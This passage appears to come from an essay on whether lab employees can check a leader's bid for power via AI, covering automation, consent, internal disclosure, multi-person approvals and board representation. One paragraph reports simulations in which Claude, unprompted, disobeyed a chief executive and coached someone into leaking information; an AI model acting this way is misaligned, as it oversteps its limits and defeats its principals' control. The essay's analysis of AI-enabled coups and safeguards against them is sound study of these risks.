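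Automation had no clear effect on the disputes of 2026. As far as outsiders know, no lab has dealt with a protest by giving the protesters' work to AI. Google's staff had less leverage over the Pentagon agreement than over Project Maven, but layoffs, dismissals and the loss of their mailing lists are enough to explain that. OpenAI has several times as many employees as it did in 2023. Automation seems to be a reason to expect staff to lose leverage in future, but not a cause of their defeats so far.

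### Labour and consent

A leader may need both labour and consent from an employee. Consent here means the employee's willingness to let something happen when she could stop it or report it.

AI can replace employees' labour without removing the need for their consent. A lab might have AI write, test and install all the code for a new model and still require two named people to approve the release. Hundreds of engineers would no longer have any work to withhold, but the leader couldn't go ahead without those two people. A leader can also use an engineer's labour without asking for her consent, if she does part of a job without knowing its purpose.

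When a job disappears, any power its holder had to say no usually disappears too, because nobody thinks to give that power to anyone else. Automation could therefore weaken staff without any leader intending it. For example, a company that automates its security team also loses the people who might have questioned an unusual request from the chief executive.

AI workers might themselves refuse. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on simulations in which Claude disobeyed a company's chief executive and coached a person into leaking information about a dangerous model. Lynch, a researcher who discussed the findings, was pleased that Claude had tried to stop the model's release. But nobody had instructed it to leak, and he asked who would be accountable for what it did. A workforce of such systems wouldn't be loyal to one leader in the way the third premise requires. But it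 would be an unreliable safeguard, because the people who control a lab decide how to train its models and could try to train the disobedience out.

A leader would also need the consent of people outside the lab. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with it and the country needed those people's cooperation. A lab that had automated all its research would still depend on courts, customers, power companies and the police. Davidson thinks powerful enough AI could eventually replace many of these people too, but that would require far more than automating a research department.

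### Giving staff more information or more power

*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes several measures that would help employees notice a secret bid. Labs would tell a significant number of them what their most capable models can do, who is using those models, for what purpose, and with how much computing power. Anthropic already provides some of this information by letting staff with regular clearance read its Risk Reports without redactions. Records of use would help more, because an employee can know that a model is dangerous without learning of any plot. She might discover one if she could see that an executive had been running the model for weeks on a project nobody could identify.

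More disclosure inside the company makes leaks more likely, which OpenAI's leaders are unlikely to welcome after the company's search for the source of the Astra story. One compromise would be to give the full records to a rotating group of employees from different teams, though this would be of little use if the chief executive chose the group. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help anyone who found something, but employees would still need to know where to look.

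The researchers also want to divide AI development among different teams, with people in charge of each stage even after AI can do all the work, and to require several people's permission for sensitive uses of a model. They say employees should keep their influence after AI can replace them. Under these measures, a leader would still need employees' consent when she no longer needed their labour. She would also have to recruit more helpers, and if the approvers came from separate teams, it would be harder for her to choose them all. The main weakness, as the researchers accept, is that a powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Safeguards that can't be removed without another party's agreement, such as a term in a government contract, would last longer.

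Brookings, an American research institute, published a proposal to go beyond whistleblower protection. Staff would press for the right to elect a representative to the company's board, and would form works councils, through which employees advise executives. The proposal includes a thought experiment about how a discussion of firing a chief executive might go with such a representative in the room.

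Having a staff representative on OpenAI's board might have gone badly for the directors in November 2023. Four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman. If a representative who supported him had held Sutskever's seat, the vote would have been three to three and Altman would have stayed. If the representative had held a new seventh seat, the dismissal would have passed four to three. But Sutskever feared that Altman would stop the plan if he heard of it, and a representative elected by Altman's admirers might have told him. The representative could also have warned the directors that nearly all the staff would revolt, which Sutskever, an employee himself, failed to foresee.

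The main objection to strengthening staff is that they could use their power to protect a leader whom a sound board was right to remove, and their equity might give them a reason to. The objection is much stronger against some proposals than others. Staff with a vote on the board could save a bad chief executive. They couldn't do that with only the right to see how executives use the company's models or to withhold approval for a dangerous use, though they might withhold approval just to delay a project they disliked. If staff get a vote, a secret ballot after both sides have explained themselves would at least reduce the kind of pressure that some OpenAI employees felt to sign.

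Denying staff formal power wouldn't protect a sound board either. OpenAI's employees had no representative, no works council and no right to see the board's evidence, yet they defeated the directors by threatening to leave together. Companies can't forbid such a threat, but they can give employees better information for deciding whether to repeat it.
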